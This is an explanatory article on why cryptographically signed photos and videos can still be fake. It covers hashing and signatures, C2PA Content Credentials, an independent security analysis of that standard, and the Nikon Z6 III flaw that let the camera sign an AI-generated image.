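# Why signed recordings can still be fake, and how signing at capture tries to prevent it

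## What a digital signature on a recording proves

A signed recording is a photograph, video or sound file that carries a digital signature, a number that a device or program computes from the file with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Interest in signing has grown because generators now produce pictures, voices and video that pass for recordings, so people often can't tell where a file came from by examining it. In 2023 Leica released the M11-P, the first camera to attach Content Credentials to every shot. Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits that follow an open standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). In September 2026 Apple introduced an iPhone mode for taking photographs that the company promises came from a real sensor during a specific period.

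A signature is strong evidence that a file has not changed since somebody signed it. By itself, it is not evidence that a camera or microphone recorded the file's content from the world, because the signature is calculated from the file's data, regardless of where that data came from.

### Hashes, keys and a worked example

Signing begins with a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the file gives an unrelated one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25. Since there are more possible files than hashes, some files must share a hash, but nobody knows a practical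 way to find two that do. This is why the hash can be signed in place of the file.

The signer also needs a key pair: a secret key *sk*, which stays with the signer, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may have. For a file *m* with hash H(*m*), the signer computes a signature σ, and a recipient later runs a check on it:

$$\sigma = \operatorname{Sign}_{sk}(H(m)), \qquad \operatorname{Verify}_{pk}(H(m), \sigma) = \text{accept or reject}.$$

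RSA is one of the algorithms approved in *Digital Signatures*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and with tiny numbers it can be worked on a pocket calculator. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. The signer raises the hash to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder as the signature. To check it, the recipient raises the signature to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and sees whether the remainder equals the hash of the file.

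Suppose a photograph has the toy hash 5. The signer computes 5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33, and publishes the photograph with the signature 14. A recipient hashes the photograph and gets 5, then computes 14³ = 2,744, which also leaves a remainder of 5. The two values match, so the check passes.

Now someone changes one pixel, and the altered file's hash is 26. The old signature still gives 5, so the check fails. To pass it, the forger would need a signature that gives 26, and making one requires the secret key.

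Finally, the key's owner makes a picture with an AI image generator, and its hash is 8. The owner signs it by computing 8⁷ = 2,097,152, which leaves 2. The recipient computes 2³ = 8, finds that it matches the hash, and accepts the picture. The signature is valid because no step in the calculation depends on whether a camera took the picture.

Adam Horshack has demonstrated the same thing with a real camera, a Nikon Z6 III, which signed an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but more than six months later one widely used checking tool still reported the signature as valid (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*).

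### How hard forgery is

The toy key is worthless because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11, and anyone who knows the factors can work out the secret key. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. Most camera signatures rely on a different problem, about points on an elliptic curve. The usual curve is P-256, and *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Apple's sensor key uses it. Until recently, a textbook could say without qualification that nobody can forge such a signature without the secret key.

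That sentence needs a caveat as of December 2026. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency's advisory, quoted in Tsai's (2026) *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, cites recent discoveries that affect some systems now in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some current cryptography. The statement describes no immediate threat to the public, and NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected.

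The joint statement does not name the algorithms. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people after a briefing to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) infers the same about P-256 but concedes that no public paper gives the details. So there is a well-informed suspicion that camera signatures in particular are weak, but nobody outside a small circle can yet say how weak.

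If someone could derive a camera's secret key from its public key, a valid signature would no longer show that the camera had signed the recording. A maker can respond by changing the algorithm. Apple already puts a hybrid post-quantum signature on its finished pictures, although the sensor's own key is still P-256. A new algorithm wouldn't stop the signed AI picture, which would pass the check under any signature scheme.

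### Certificates and the Leica that was a Game Boy

A public key is only a number, so a recipient needs some reason to connect it with a camera maker or a newspaper. A certificate supplies that connection. It is a small file containing a public key and a name, signed by an issuer that is supposed to confirm that the two belong together. The recipient checks the issuer's signature with the issuer's own public key, which may come with a certificate from another issuer, and so on up to a "root" that the recipient has decided in advance to trust. Checking a signed media file therefore means confirming that the hash matches the file and that the certificate leads back to a trusted root (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026, *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*).

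*Falsified Photos: Fooling Adobe's Cryptographically-Signed Metadata* (30 November 2023), on the electronics site Hackaday, shows what happens when a tool doesn't check who issued a certificate. The site's writer made a certificate in the name "Leica Camera AG", with no issuer behind it, and used it to sign a picture from a Game Boy Camera. Adobe's public checking website then reported that the picture came from a Leica and that Leica Camera AG had signed it, and displayed the company's red logo.

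The signature was valid because it matched the key in the certificate, but the name in the certificate was false. The writer pointed out that comparing the key with Leica's real one would have exposed the trick, and guessed that the website only looked for the word "Leica" in the name. Several readers replied that the fault was in the website, not the chain of trust. They had a point, since a tool with a trust list, meaning a list of the issuers whose certificates it accepts, would have caught this fake. But a viewer who sees a red logo can't tell whether it came from a tool that uses a trust list.

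In the slides *Authenticity from the attacker's perspective*, the forensic analyst Neal Krawetz says that a viewer of signed media has to trust that the certificate went to an authorised source, that the signer reviewed the content and its description before signing, and that the checking tool works properly. Krawetz adds that the C2PA standard does not require signers to review either the content or its description.

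### What a valid signature establishes

NIST's short answer is that a signature assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information, and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds a legal use: the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, which makes it hard for the signer to disown the file later. For a recording, this comes down to the following:

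- These bits. The bytes that passed the check are the bytes somebody signed. This covers only the bytes that went into the hash, and some formats leave part of the file out.
- This key. Whoever signed had the use of the secret key. That person need not be its owner. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, find that most platforms can stop an intruder from copying a key out of a device, but have very limited means of stopping an unauthorised program from using the key where it sits.
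- This certificate holder. An issuer on the recipient's trust list has vouched that the key belongs to the name in the certificate.

A signature does not show what happened to a recording before it was signed. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) argues that a program that signs files can protect only the data it is given and cannot check whether the pixels came from the device's camera. Jang calls the result "garbage in, gospel out", and in a comparison of methods rates software signing high for protecting the signed record and zero for establishing where the content came from. Jang is promoting a hardware alternative and so has a reason to rate software signing poorly. But Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA and has reason to speak well of it, reaches the same conclusion. Young and colleagues write that when a signed record is valid, the media is unchanged since the record was created, but the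 claims in the record may still be inaccurate.

Those claims include the date, the place, the camera model and the list of edits. The signature protects them from later tampering just as it protects the pixels, even if a claim, such as the date, was false when it was signed. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a check also cannot reveal an event missing from the record, or establish that the scene itself is true. A staged photograph validly signed by an untampered camera passes every test described so far.

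Signatures are still useful when the reader already trusts the signer. If a news agency signs its photographs, a reader who finds one anywhere can be confident that it is the picture the agency released, and can then rely on the agency's reputation. A signature is much less useful on a picture from a stranger's phone at the scene of an explosion, because the reader has no opinion of the signer and wants to know whether the picture shows what was in front of the camera.

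### Post-capture and capture-time integrity

A reader might want two assurances from a signature. Post-capture integrity means that a file has not changed since it was signed. Capture-time integrity means that the signed data is what a physical sensor recorded at a certain time. The signed AI picture has post-capture integrity but no capture-time integrity.

Could a cleverer signature scheme provide both? It could not, and the argument is short. Suppose that a file *m* reached a signing key by one of two routes: from the sensor next to the key, or from an image generator by way of some flaw in the device. The check takes the file, the signature and the public key as its inputs. The route is not among them. The check must therefore return the same answer in both cases, whatever algorithm it uses. To get from a valid signature to a real recording, a further premise has to come in:

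1. The check passes, so this key signed *m*.
2. This key signs only what its own sensor recorded.
3. So the sensor recorded *m*.

Mathematics supports the first line if the key has stayed secret. The second line depends on the physical device, including how the factory built it, whether anyone has opened it, what software it runs, and whether its sensor data can come from anything other than the lens. The general form of this premise is the trusted-sensor assumption, that the sensor and its signing key are genuine and intact, and that the sensor takes input only from the physical world. A compromised recorder is a device that breaks this assumption because of a flaw, an intruder or its own owner.

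More cryptography doesn't remove the need to trust the device that signs a recording. Many chips can produce an attestation, a signed statement about which device or software is running, and a recipient can check it as easily as the recording's signature. But the attestation is signed with another key, and somebody has to vouch for the chip that holds it. The chain of signed statements ends with a manufacturer's assurance about its own hardware. An attestation also identifies a program without proving how the program behaves. Husain and Nguyen quote an older work by Haldar and colleagues, who observed that cryptography is good at certifying entities and unsuited to certifying behaviour.

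Engineers can make the premise smaller and easier to believe, and projects differ a good deal in how far they go. *snaproot* (2026) describes an application that registers a photograph's hash as soon as the user takes it. This guarantees only that the bytes the phone's operating system delivered to the application existed at that time and have not changed since. It does not guarantee that those bytes came straight from the sensor. The paper describes this remaining gap as narrow on an unmodified phone, which is reasonable, but someone who sets out to deceive will probably modify the phone.

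Systems that sign a recording at the moment of capture try to close the gap between what the sensor recorded and what gets signed. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture*, from a research group at Stanford that has worked with Canon, Leica and Reuters, compares the result to a birth certificate that traces back to the original sensor and the time of capture. Apple makes the same type of claim when it promises a real photograph from a real iPhone sensor. Both claims depend on the signed data having come from the sensor, as well as on the file being unchanged since it was signed.

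### From the scene to the viewer

A recording goes through several steps before anyone sees or hears it. A sensor turns light or sound from a scene into raw data. The scene may be a real event, a staged one, or a screen showing a generated video. Processing then turns the raw data into something a person can view or hear. At some point the recording is signed with a key, and some evidence of the time may be added to the signature. The file then goes to a viewer, who usually relies on a tool to check it and sees only what the tool displays.

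Where along this path the signature goes matters a great deal, and the one-pixel example shows why. Write R for the raw data from a camera's sensor and J for the finished picture, as Husain and Nguyen do. Raw data is not a viewable photograph. The camera or some other computer must develop it, which means reconstructing full colour, adjusting brightness, correcting for the lens and compressing the result:

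$$J = \operatorname{Develop}(R; C),$$

where C stands for the processing settings. Development alters practically every pixel, so a signature on R fails when anyone checks it against J. A maker who signs J instead gets a signature that viewers can check directly, but every component that handled the data between the lens and the key then has to be trustworthy. A maker who signs R leaves very little room for interference before signing, and must then find some other way to convince the viewer that J is an honest development of R.

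## How Content Credentials record where a file came from

Most cameras that sign pictures today sign the finished picture, and other companies' software has to be able to read the signature. The common format is the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021, and Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024. Version 2.3 of the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), came out in January 2026, and version 2.4 followed in April.

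Under the coalition's principles, the specifications cover only whether a tool can confirm that a file's recorded history belongs to the file, has the right form and is free from tampering. They should not include judgments about whether that history is "good" or "bad".

### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a collapsed bridge with a camera that supports the C2PA standard. As the camera saves the JPEG, it builds a manifest, the signed record that travels with the file. The camera first adds assertions, which are labelled statements about the picture: the make of the camera, the location, a thumbnail, and an action marking the file's creation. The action has a source-type field, where the signer states whether the file came from a camera or, say, an AI model. C2PA distinguishes assertions the signer makes itself from those it gathers from elsewhere.

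One assertion contains a hash of the file, which ties the manifest to this particular picture. C2PA calls this a hard binding. The manifest sits inside the JPEG, and a hash can't cover the spot where it will itself be written, so the assertion lists byte ranges to skip, called exclusion ranges. C2PA also lets signers exclude other parts of the file, such as ordinary metadata.

The camera then puts the hashes of all the assertions into one list, the claim, and signs it:

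$$a_1 = H(m \setminus E), \qquad c = \big(H(a_1), \ldots, H(a_n)\big), \qquad \sigma = \operatorname{Sign}_{sk}(H(c)).$$

Here *m* is the file, *E* the exclusion range, *a*₁ the assertion containing the file's hash, and *a*₂ to *a*ₙ the other assertions. If someone changes a pixel, the file no longer matches *a*₁. If someone changes the recorded location, that assertion no longer matches its hash in *c*, and if they update *c* to match, *c* no longer matches the signature. So one signature protects the picture and everything the camera recorded about it, except the bytes in *E*.

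A time-stamping authority, a service that signs the current time together with a hash it receives, can add evidence of when a file was signed. The time-stamp lets a tool accept the signature after the camera's certificate has expired, because it shows that the certificate was still valid at the time of signing. Google's Pixel 10 phones produce trusted time-stamps themselves, so this works offline.

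The photographer sends the file to a picture desk, where an editor crops it and brightens the shadows. These edits change the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches the file. The editing program checks the camera's manifest, keeps it, and adds a second one. The second manifest lists the camera's picture as an ingredient, along with the result of the check and the actions taken since (opened, cropped, brightened). It also holds a hash of the new file, and the editing program signs it with its own key. C2PA calls the newest manifest the active manifest, and a tool can compare the current file only with that manifest's hash.

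The reader gets the cropped picture and the camera's signed record, but the camera's full picture is gone, except perhaps for a thumbnail. Without the full picture, nobody can recompute the camera's hash. The reader therefore has to rely on the editing program's account of what it did to judge whether the published picture is a faithful crop of the one the camera signed. That account may also have gaps, since version 2.3 only recommends that a list of actions state whether it is complete.

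Nobody can alter an assertion once a claim includes it, but a later signer can redact it, for example because the exact location would endanger someone the photographer spoke to. The later claim has to declare the redaction.

The agency may then sign a third manifest in its own name. The standard's default trust list is little help in checking that signature, because it covers certificates for hardware and software. C2PA set up this list in version 2.0, from January 2024, and also took named people out of its metadata. The camera's certificate therefore identifies a product and not the photographer. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, has a separate list for publishers, which includes Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

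When a reader opens the picture in a checking tool, the tool finds the active manifest, verifies the signature on the claim, looks at the time-stamp and any revocation information, goes through the assertions and ingredients, and hashes the file. C2PA calls a manifest well formed if its structure follows the standard, valid if the cryptographic checks also pass, and trusted if the signer's certificate also leads back to a trust list. The Game Boy picture signed as Leica could have been valid at most. The reader sees a short display with the signer's name, the date, and some version of the edit history.

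Often there will be no manifest to display, because the standard doesn't protect against its complete removal. A screenshot or a change of file format can also remove it. Jia and colleagues recommend pairing the manifest with a watermark, which carries much less information but can survive long enough to lead a tool to a stored copy of the manifest. C2PA supports this and calls it soft binding. If neither survives, the file's origin is unresolved.

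### Live video and surveillance cameras

The largest addition in version 2.3 was support for live video. A broadcaster can't hash a stream that hasn't finished, so it has to sign the stream in segments. C2PA lets it either put a whole manifest in every segment or attach a smaller signed record to each one. Version 2.3 also extended manifests to plain text, Ogg Vorbis audio and very large AVI files, and added actions such as resizing and markup. A manifest can now state which version of the standard it follows, and which trust list a program used when it checked an ingredient. Tools had been disagreeing partly because this information was missing.

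Surveillance cameras also record continuously, and they have a separate signing scheme from ONVIF, the industry body whose standards let security cameras and recorders from different companies work together. Compressed video consists of short groups of frames, each starting with a complete picture followed by frames that mostly store changes to it. A camera using this scheme hashes the frames in a group, signs the collected hashes, and inserts the signature into the stream as extra data that ordinary players skip. It also links each group to its neighbour, so a checking tool can detect when, for example, ten seconds have been cut from the middle of a recording.

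ONVIF signing suits footage that one owner keeps and later hands to the police or a court, who need to know whether the export is complete and which camera it came from. If one group of frames is damaged, the rest of the recording can still be verified. However, ONVIF signing records no ingredients or edit history, and converting the video to another format destroys the signatures. A C2PA manifest is designed for files that many people will change before they reach the reader. The schemes share the trusted-sensor assumption. An ONVIF camera signs the frames that its video encoder produces, but the signature does not show what fed the encoder.

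### Who gets a certificate

Whether a tool reports a manifest as trusted depends on which issuers C2PA accepts. The Content Authenticity Initiative is an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard and maintains free software for it. Its *Trust lists* describes two lists that C2PA keeps, one of issuers that give certificates to signing products and one of time-stamping authorities. Goedecke, a software engineer with a blog, counted 26 certificates on the first list. Until the end of 2025, a developer could instead buy a certificate from any issuer and ask to be added to an interim list, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate* explains. Since then, products that want official recognition have needed a certificate from an issuer on C2PA's own list.

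They also have to pass the C2PA conformance program, which opened quietly in June 2025 and covers products that sign, products that check, and certificate issuers. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes the application process. Applicants sign a legal agreement and submit evidence such as diagrams and documentation. The maker of a signing product also has to describe how the product creates and stores keys and how it resists misuse. Staff settle any questions with the applicant, and accepted products go on a public list.

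Each signing certificate carries an assurance level, 1 or 2. C2PA sets the highest level a product can have based on its overall design, but a particular phone or program can receive a certificate at a lower level. An issuer may also require hardware-backed attestation from the device before issuing a certificate. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach level 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, in large part because of its hardware protections.

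Each level expresses confidence that the claims a product signs reflect the product's intended behaviour. A level 2 phone that photographs a printed fake is behaving as intended, so its level does not show that the scene in the photo was real.

### What an independent team found

In April 2026 Golaszewski and colleagues published the first comprehensive security analysis of the standard by outsiders. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member is at the US National Security Agency. Another member, Krawetz, has been criticizing the standard since 2021. Their full paper covers version 2.2 of the specification, several checking tools, and version 0.1 of the conformance program. The team's summary extends the findings to version 2.4 of the specification.

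The team began by asking what the standard promises, and found only two security claims:

- Claim integrity: conforming tools can detect tampering with the credentials.
- Weak file integrity: conforming tools can detect a change to the file outside the exclusion range.

It then added goals that it thinks any system of this type needs:

- Timestamp agreement: the camera and the checking tool agree on the time-stamp.
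- Validator consistency: conforming tools that use the same version and trust lists agree on whether a claim is valid.
- Strong file integrity: conforming tools can detect a change to any bit of the file.

The team analyzed the core protocol with a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer. The user describes which messages each party sends and receives, then assumes that one party has finished its part, for example that a checking tool has accepted a claim. The program searches for every essentially different way this could have happened, given an adversary who can intercept and replace messages but can't break the cryptography. If every case includes a camera that signed the same values, then the camera and the tool agree on those values.

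The models showed that the two sides agree on the assertions but not on the time-stamp. The time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing the camera signs refers to the time-stamp, so someone can replace it and the manifest still passes every check. The team changed the date on a sample image, and the public tools displayed the new date without indicating that it might not be the original. This would be serious for the bridge photograph, because a picture of an old collapse with a new date can serve as disinformation.

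The exclusion range is a different problem because it works as designed. C2PA allows it partly for privacy, so that a photographer can remove a location afterwards, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the location in it. The team changed the coordinates in a Pixel photograph, and ProofMode Verify, a conforming tool, displayed the false location without a warning. A reader may well assume that the signature protects the location as it protects the pixels. The team suggests that the photographer's device could handle redactions with additional signatures, which would leave no unprotected bytes.

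C2PA's revocation rules include another privacy choice that seems to have backfired. Checking whether an issuer has withdrawn a certificate is optional. Tools that do check must use a protocol that checks one certificate at a time, and C2PA forbids them from downloading the issuer's whole list of revoked certificates instead. The team argues that downloading the list is better for privacy, which seems right because it doesn't reveal which certificate someone is interested in. The Nikon case shows the effect of making checks optional. One conforming tool kept accepting the signed AI image and another called it invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

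The team also found tools that disagreed about whether the same image was valid, and about whether it was AI-generated. The team blames missing information, rules that let a tool ignore malformed fields, and a certification process that doesn't look at the products' code. A file can also stop passing validation as it ages. An image from a pilot project of the Arizona Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. That is less than the 22 months for which US law requires officials to keep election records. C2PA's own example of a camera photograph has a manifest that remains valid indefinitely, which presumably assumes a trusted time-stamp.

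The team says that certification under the conformance program rests largely on what applicants report about themselves, with no examination of how the product works. The Content Authenticity Initiative's own account of diagrams and documentation fits this description. In the paper's abstract, the team goes further and says that the program has no defined requirements. This is too strong, because C2PA publishes security requirements for products that sign. In the summary, the team says more carefully that the program sets no security requirements for products that check credentials. That is still a real gap, because a reader depends entirely on the checking tool.

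The team concludes that C2PA fails all five goals, although the same group said in February 2026 that it does achieve its limited goal of making tampering with assertions evident. The two findings differ because of revocation. Someone with a compromised key can sign any record, and a tool that never checks for revocation will accept it, so every goal fails. If the key has never leaked, the team's own models support claim integrity. The conclusion is therefore fair for the deployed system, but it doesn't mean that strangers can rewrite an agency's manifests at will. The advice to keep C2PA away from financial disclosures, journalism and legal evidence for now seems reasonable to the extent that those uses depend on dates and locations, which are C2PA's weakest parts.

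C2PA's announcements up to 31 July 2026 contain no reply. The team reports that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 include some of its suggestions. The new, optional field for the version number is probably one of them. The first Pixel 10 software had left important metadata out of the signed claim. Versions 2.2 and 2.3 both moved the other way on the exclusion range, giving signers more freedom to exclude parts of a file. The team says version 2.4 addresses none of its concerns.

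### Signing far from a data centre

A Microsoft study by Young and colleagues supports the standard but raises doubts about cameras. It examined when a tool can verify a file's record with high confidence. The researchers considered files protected by a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint (a hash that survives small changes), and listed 60 combinations of results that a tool might get after various attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence. In those, either the file had a manifest that passed all the checks, or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file.

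Even then, Microsoft can vouch for the accuracy of the statements in a record only if it generated and signed the media in its own data centres, where the administrators have strong reasons to run the service honestly. That works for AI images, but it can't work in the same way for a recording of the bridge, because the camera has to be at the bridge and not in a data centre.

The study finds that high-confidence results are not feasible when a conventional offline device adds the record. A PC's owner usually has full control of its software, and can replace the program that writes the manifest or alter it while it runs. Phones are more secure because their systems can detect some tampering and attest to the program that is running. Security varies widely among dedicated cameras, and expensive models are more likely to have secure chips. The study mainly recommends signing inside isolated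 hardware and using certificates that state how secure the signing environment was. But it warns that the isolated hardware must also account for the data other components pass to it for signing.

Microsoft sells cloud services, and one of its stated worries is that unreliable local signing would damage the reputation of cloud-hosted records. That is a reason to read the comparison with some care. But the technical point about owners and their PCs doesn't depend on Microsoft's interests, and the study also acknowledges that local signing is necessary where internet access is poor or the situation is dangerous.

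The study recommends that public tools show only high-confidence results by default and clearly mark any weaker results they do show. Forensic investigators should have access to the weaker signals. For offline devices, the study recommends that tools show a record that passes the checks, but in a way that discourages overreliance when the certificate has a low security level. It notes that there is no guidance yet on how to display this. If each platform designs its own display, the same photograph may look reliable on one site and dubious on another.

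The amount of detail a display shows also matters. In one of the study's scenarios, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph, and the tool signs a truthful record that it used AI. A display that says only "AI-modified" then discredits a real event, while one that shows the original thumbnail and marks the edited area lets the reader see that only a patch of sky changed. In another scenario, a fake carries a stolen but still accepted certificate and a statement that a camera captured it. No display can help there until someone reports the theft and the trust list is updated.

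Readers may also wrongly distrust a file because it has no record. The study warns that as signed media become common, people may grow more sceptical of unsigned media, which could include footage of atrocities from witnesses whose phones could not sign it. If that happens, the study suggests, tools might have to state that they cannot establish a file's origin, instead of showing nothing.

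## When a device signs data its sensor did not capture

A camera can sign a picture only after the picture reaches the part that does the signing. Until then, the picture is unsigned data passing through components designed for speed and image quality. If other data replaces the picture along the way, the camera signs that data instead. A device is a compromised recorder if someone can make it do this.

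### From the lens to the memory card

In an ordinary camera with 24 million pixels, each pixel measures the brightness of red, green or blue light, and the sensor chip turns the measurement into a number, often of 14 bits. At that size, one frame takes up 24 million × 14 ÷ 8 = 42 million bytes. The sensor sends the frame over an electrical link to the camera's main chip, the image processor, which holds it in working memory while developing it into a JPEG. The camera then signs the JPEG and saves it to the memory card. Firmware, the software built into the camera, runs these steps and so determines what gets signed.

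The signing key may be stored in the processor or in a separate protected chip. If that chip receives only the 32-byte hash, it cannot determine whether the hash came from a photograph, a drawing or a spreadsheet.

Michael J. Hußmann of the magazine Docma, quoted in heise's *Photo news*, argues that there is only one chance to document a picture's creation in a forgery-proof way, namely when the camera stores the file. That is a fair description of cameras like this one, but by then the data has already existed without a signature in several places:

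- On the link. The numbers leaving the sensor carry no signature, and the processor can't tell whether they came from the sensor or from something connected in its place.
- In working memory. Frames wait here before and after development, and a program with enough control over the camera can change them. During a burst of shots many frames wait at once. Nikon's manual page for the Z6 III, Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, warns that the buffer may hold less when the camera is also recording provenance.
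- On the memory card. Cameras store raw files here, and some functions read them back in. Since the card is removable, a file on it may have come from anywhere.
- In the settings. The date usually comes from a clock that the owner can set.

A device's firmware handles the sensor data before the device signs it. If someone replaces the firmware, or if the original has a bug, the device can sign the wrong data even though no one has tampered with the key.

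The signature covers whatever data reached the signer, whether or not it came from the sensor. For a camera like this one, the trusted-sensor assumption is therefore that data from another source could not have entered at any of the listed places.

Some of these places are much harder to reach than others. Feeding false data into the link requires opening the camera and knowing a fair amount about electronics. Changing the firmware requires getting past any protections the maker has built in. Putting a file on a memory card takes no skill, so a function that reads files from the card and passes them on for signing is a bad thing to overlook.

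### The owner as the forger

In most uses of digital signatures, the signer wants to sign only genuine data. A software company signs its updates so that customers can reject an attacker's fakes. It guards its signing key and is harmed if someone uses the key to sign a fake. The attacker is an outsider who has to break in and may get caught.

With a signing camera, the attacker may be the person who bought it. Someone who wants to fake a car accident for an insurer, or an atrocity for the newspapers, already owns a device that produces real signatures and needs to get it to sign a false record. The certificate identifies the camera model and not the owner, so a signed fake damages the manufacturer's reputation first. The owner can open the camera at home, study it for months and buy another if it breaks. This is not very expensive, since a Z6 III cost $2,697 in the United States in September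 2025, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

The problem is older than signed photographs. Truck drivers have tampered with the tachographs that record their driving hours, and pay-television subscribers hacked the smart cards broadcasters sent them. In each case the maker had to protect a device against its own user, which is harder than protecting a server in a locked room.

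At least one enthusiast has run unapproved software on a modern camera for fun. Nikon Rumors' *Someone managed to run DOOM on a Nikon Z6 II camera* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the software engineer and hobby photographer Arne Baeyens got the 1993 video game DOOM to run on a Nikon Z6 II. Baeyens also released an emulator of the camera's processor, a program that imitates the chip on an ordinary computer, so other people can now study it without owning the camera. The Z6 II is an older model than the Z6 III and doesn't sign pictures, and running a game on it exposes no signing key. But someone with a financial or military motive would presumably try harder than a hobbyist.

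How much this matters depends on who owns the camera. A news agency that issues cameras to its staff can choose who uses them, keep the firmware up to date and dismiss anyone who cheats. An insurer that receives signed photographs of a dented car can do none of this, and the sender stands to gain from a fake.

### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon (2025) released firmware 2.00 for the Z6 III on 27 August 2025. The update made the camera the first Nikon product to support C2PA, through a new Nikon Authenticity Service. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators, promising that it would let them prove a photo came from a Nikon camera. Owners had to apply through Nikon's cloud service and then load a certificate from an outside issuer onto the camera. The function was open to the public, although Nikon regarded it as a beta version.

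Adam Horshack, the photographer who later got a Z6 III to sign an AI image, reported a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure function about a week after the release. His report appeared on 3 September in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). The function blends several exposures into one JPEG and lets the photographer choose a raw file already on the memory card as the first. The camera accepted raw files from other Z6 III bodies and signed the blended picture as if it had captured every exposure itself.

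In the notation used earlier for development, the finished picture was

$$J = \operatorname{Develop}(\operatorname{Blend}(R_1, R_2); C),$$

where *R*₂ came from the camera's own sensor and *R*₁ came from the card. A signature on *J* supports the statement that this camera took this picture only if both *R*₁ and *R*₂ came from its sensor. The firmware made sure of this for *R*₂ and didn't check *R*₁, as the camera writer Thom Hogan explains in zsystemuser's *Content Inauthentication*. And since the photographer could arrange for *R*₂ to contribute nothing visible, the signed picture could consist entirely of something the camera had never seen.

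Horshack had two Nikon Z6 III cameras, only one of which had a certificate. For the first signed fake, Horshack photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack" with the camera that had no certificate. The other camera signed the photo, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking tool accepted it.

For the next fake, Horshack used Google's Gemini to make a picture of a pug flying a passenger jet, then got the Z6 III to sign an exact digital copy of it. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* carries Horshack's account, in which Horshack stresses that this was not a photograph of a screen. The colours were wrong, but only because Horshack hadn't yet had time to write a better colour conversion. This is stronger evidence of a flaw in the camera than the first experiment, because filming a screen can fool even a camera that works properly, whereas here the image went in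 as data without light reaching a sensor.

Horshack called the function a "soft target" and pointed out that the cryptography had not failed. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* agreed, but added that the flaw made the cryptography essentially meaningless. That is true of pictures from this camera, because its key signed whatever the firmware submitted. The owner could exploit this by using a feature described in the manual, without copying the key or altering the firmware.

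Nikon seems to have partly recognized the danger. It stated in a footnote to its announcement that images edited in the camera do not receive provenance information. Combining a stored file with a new exposure is effectively an edit, but the camera treats multiple exposure as a way of taking pictures, which is presumably why the rule did not cover it.

Commentators quickly suggested two fixes. The camera could sign a multiple exposure only if the stored file already had a valid record, which Hogan thought would be fairly simple. Or it could leave all multiple exposures unsigned, an option that Horshack raised and PetaPixel thought perfectly reasonable. The second option looks safer, because the camera wouldn't have to check files from elsewhere, and few news photographers need a signed double exposure. C2PA would also allow the camera to list the stored file as an ingredient and record that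 the file had no history of its own. The signature would then be truthful, but readers would depend on the checking tool to show the ingredient clearly.

Hogan blamed Nikon's firmware testing, saying the company had stopped giving outside technical experts a proper chance to try new versions before release and had no formal channel for people like Horshack to report faults. heise's columnist proposed that the companies behind Content Credentials check each other's firmware for such gaps, even if that delays a launch. Both suggestions seem sensible, because someone who knows a camera's menus thoroughly, including the obscure options, is more likely to find this type of flaw than a cryptographer reviewing the signing code, which worked correctly.

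### Withdrawing the certificates

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service at about the same time. Later that month it emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that the credentials already attached to their pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains what remained unsolved after these two steps.

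The suspension stopped owners from loading new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing. Connecting a camera to Nikon's cloud service removed its certificate, so honest owners who synchronised their cameras as usual lost the ability to sign. An owner who wanted to keep making fakes could do so by staying offline. Nikon's manual describes the same weakness in ordinary use, where a camera continues to display a revoked certificate as valid if the user doesn't reconnect it.

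Horshack found that software for checking signed pictures could look up whether an issuer had revoked a certificate, but that the available tools didn't do so by default because C2PA makes the step optional. The fakes failed when a user forced the check, but a reader with default settings still saw a valid signature. PetaPixel reported this in September, while Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November, so the two accounts differ by some weeks on when it took effect. Horshack asked the maintainers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to make the lookup standard.

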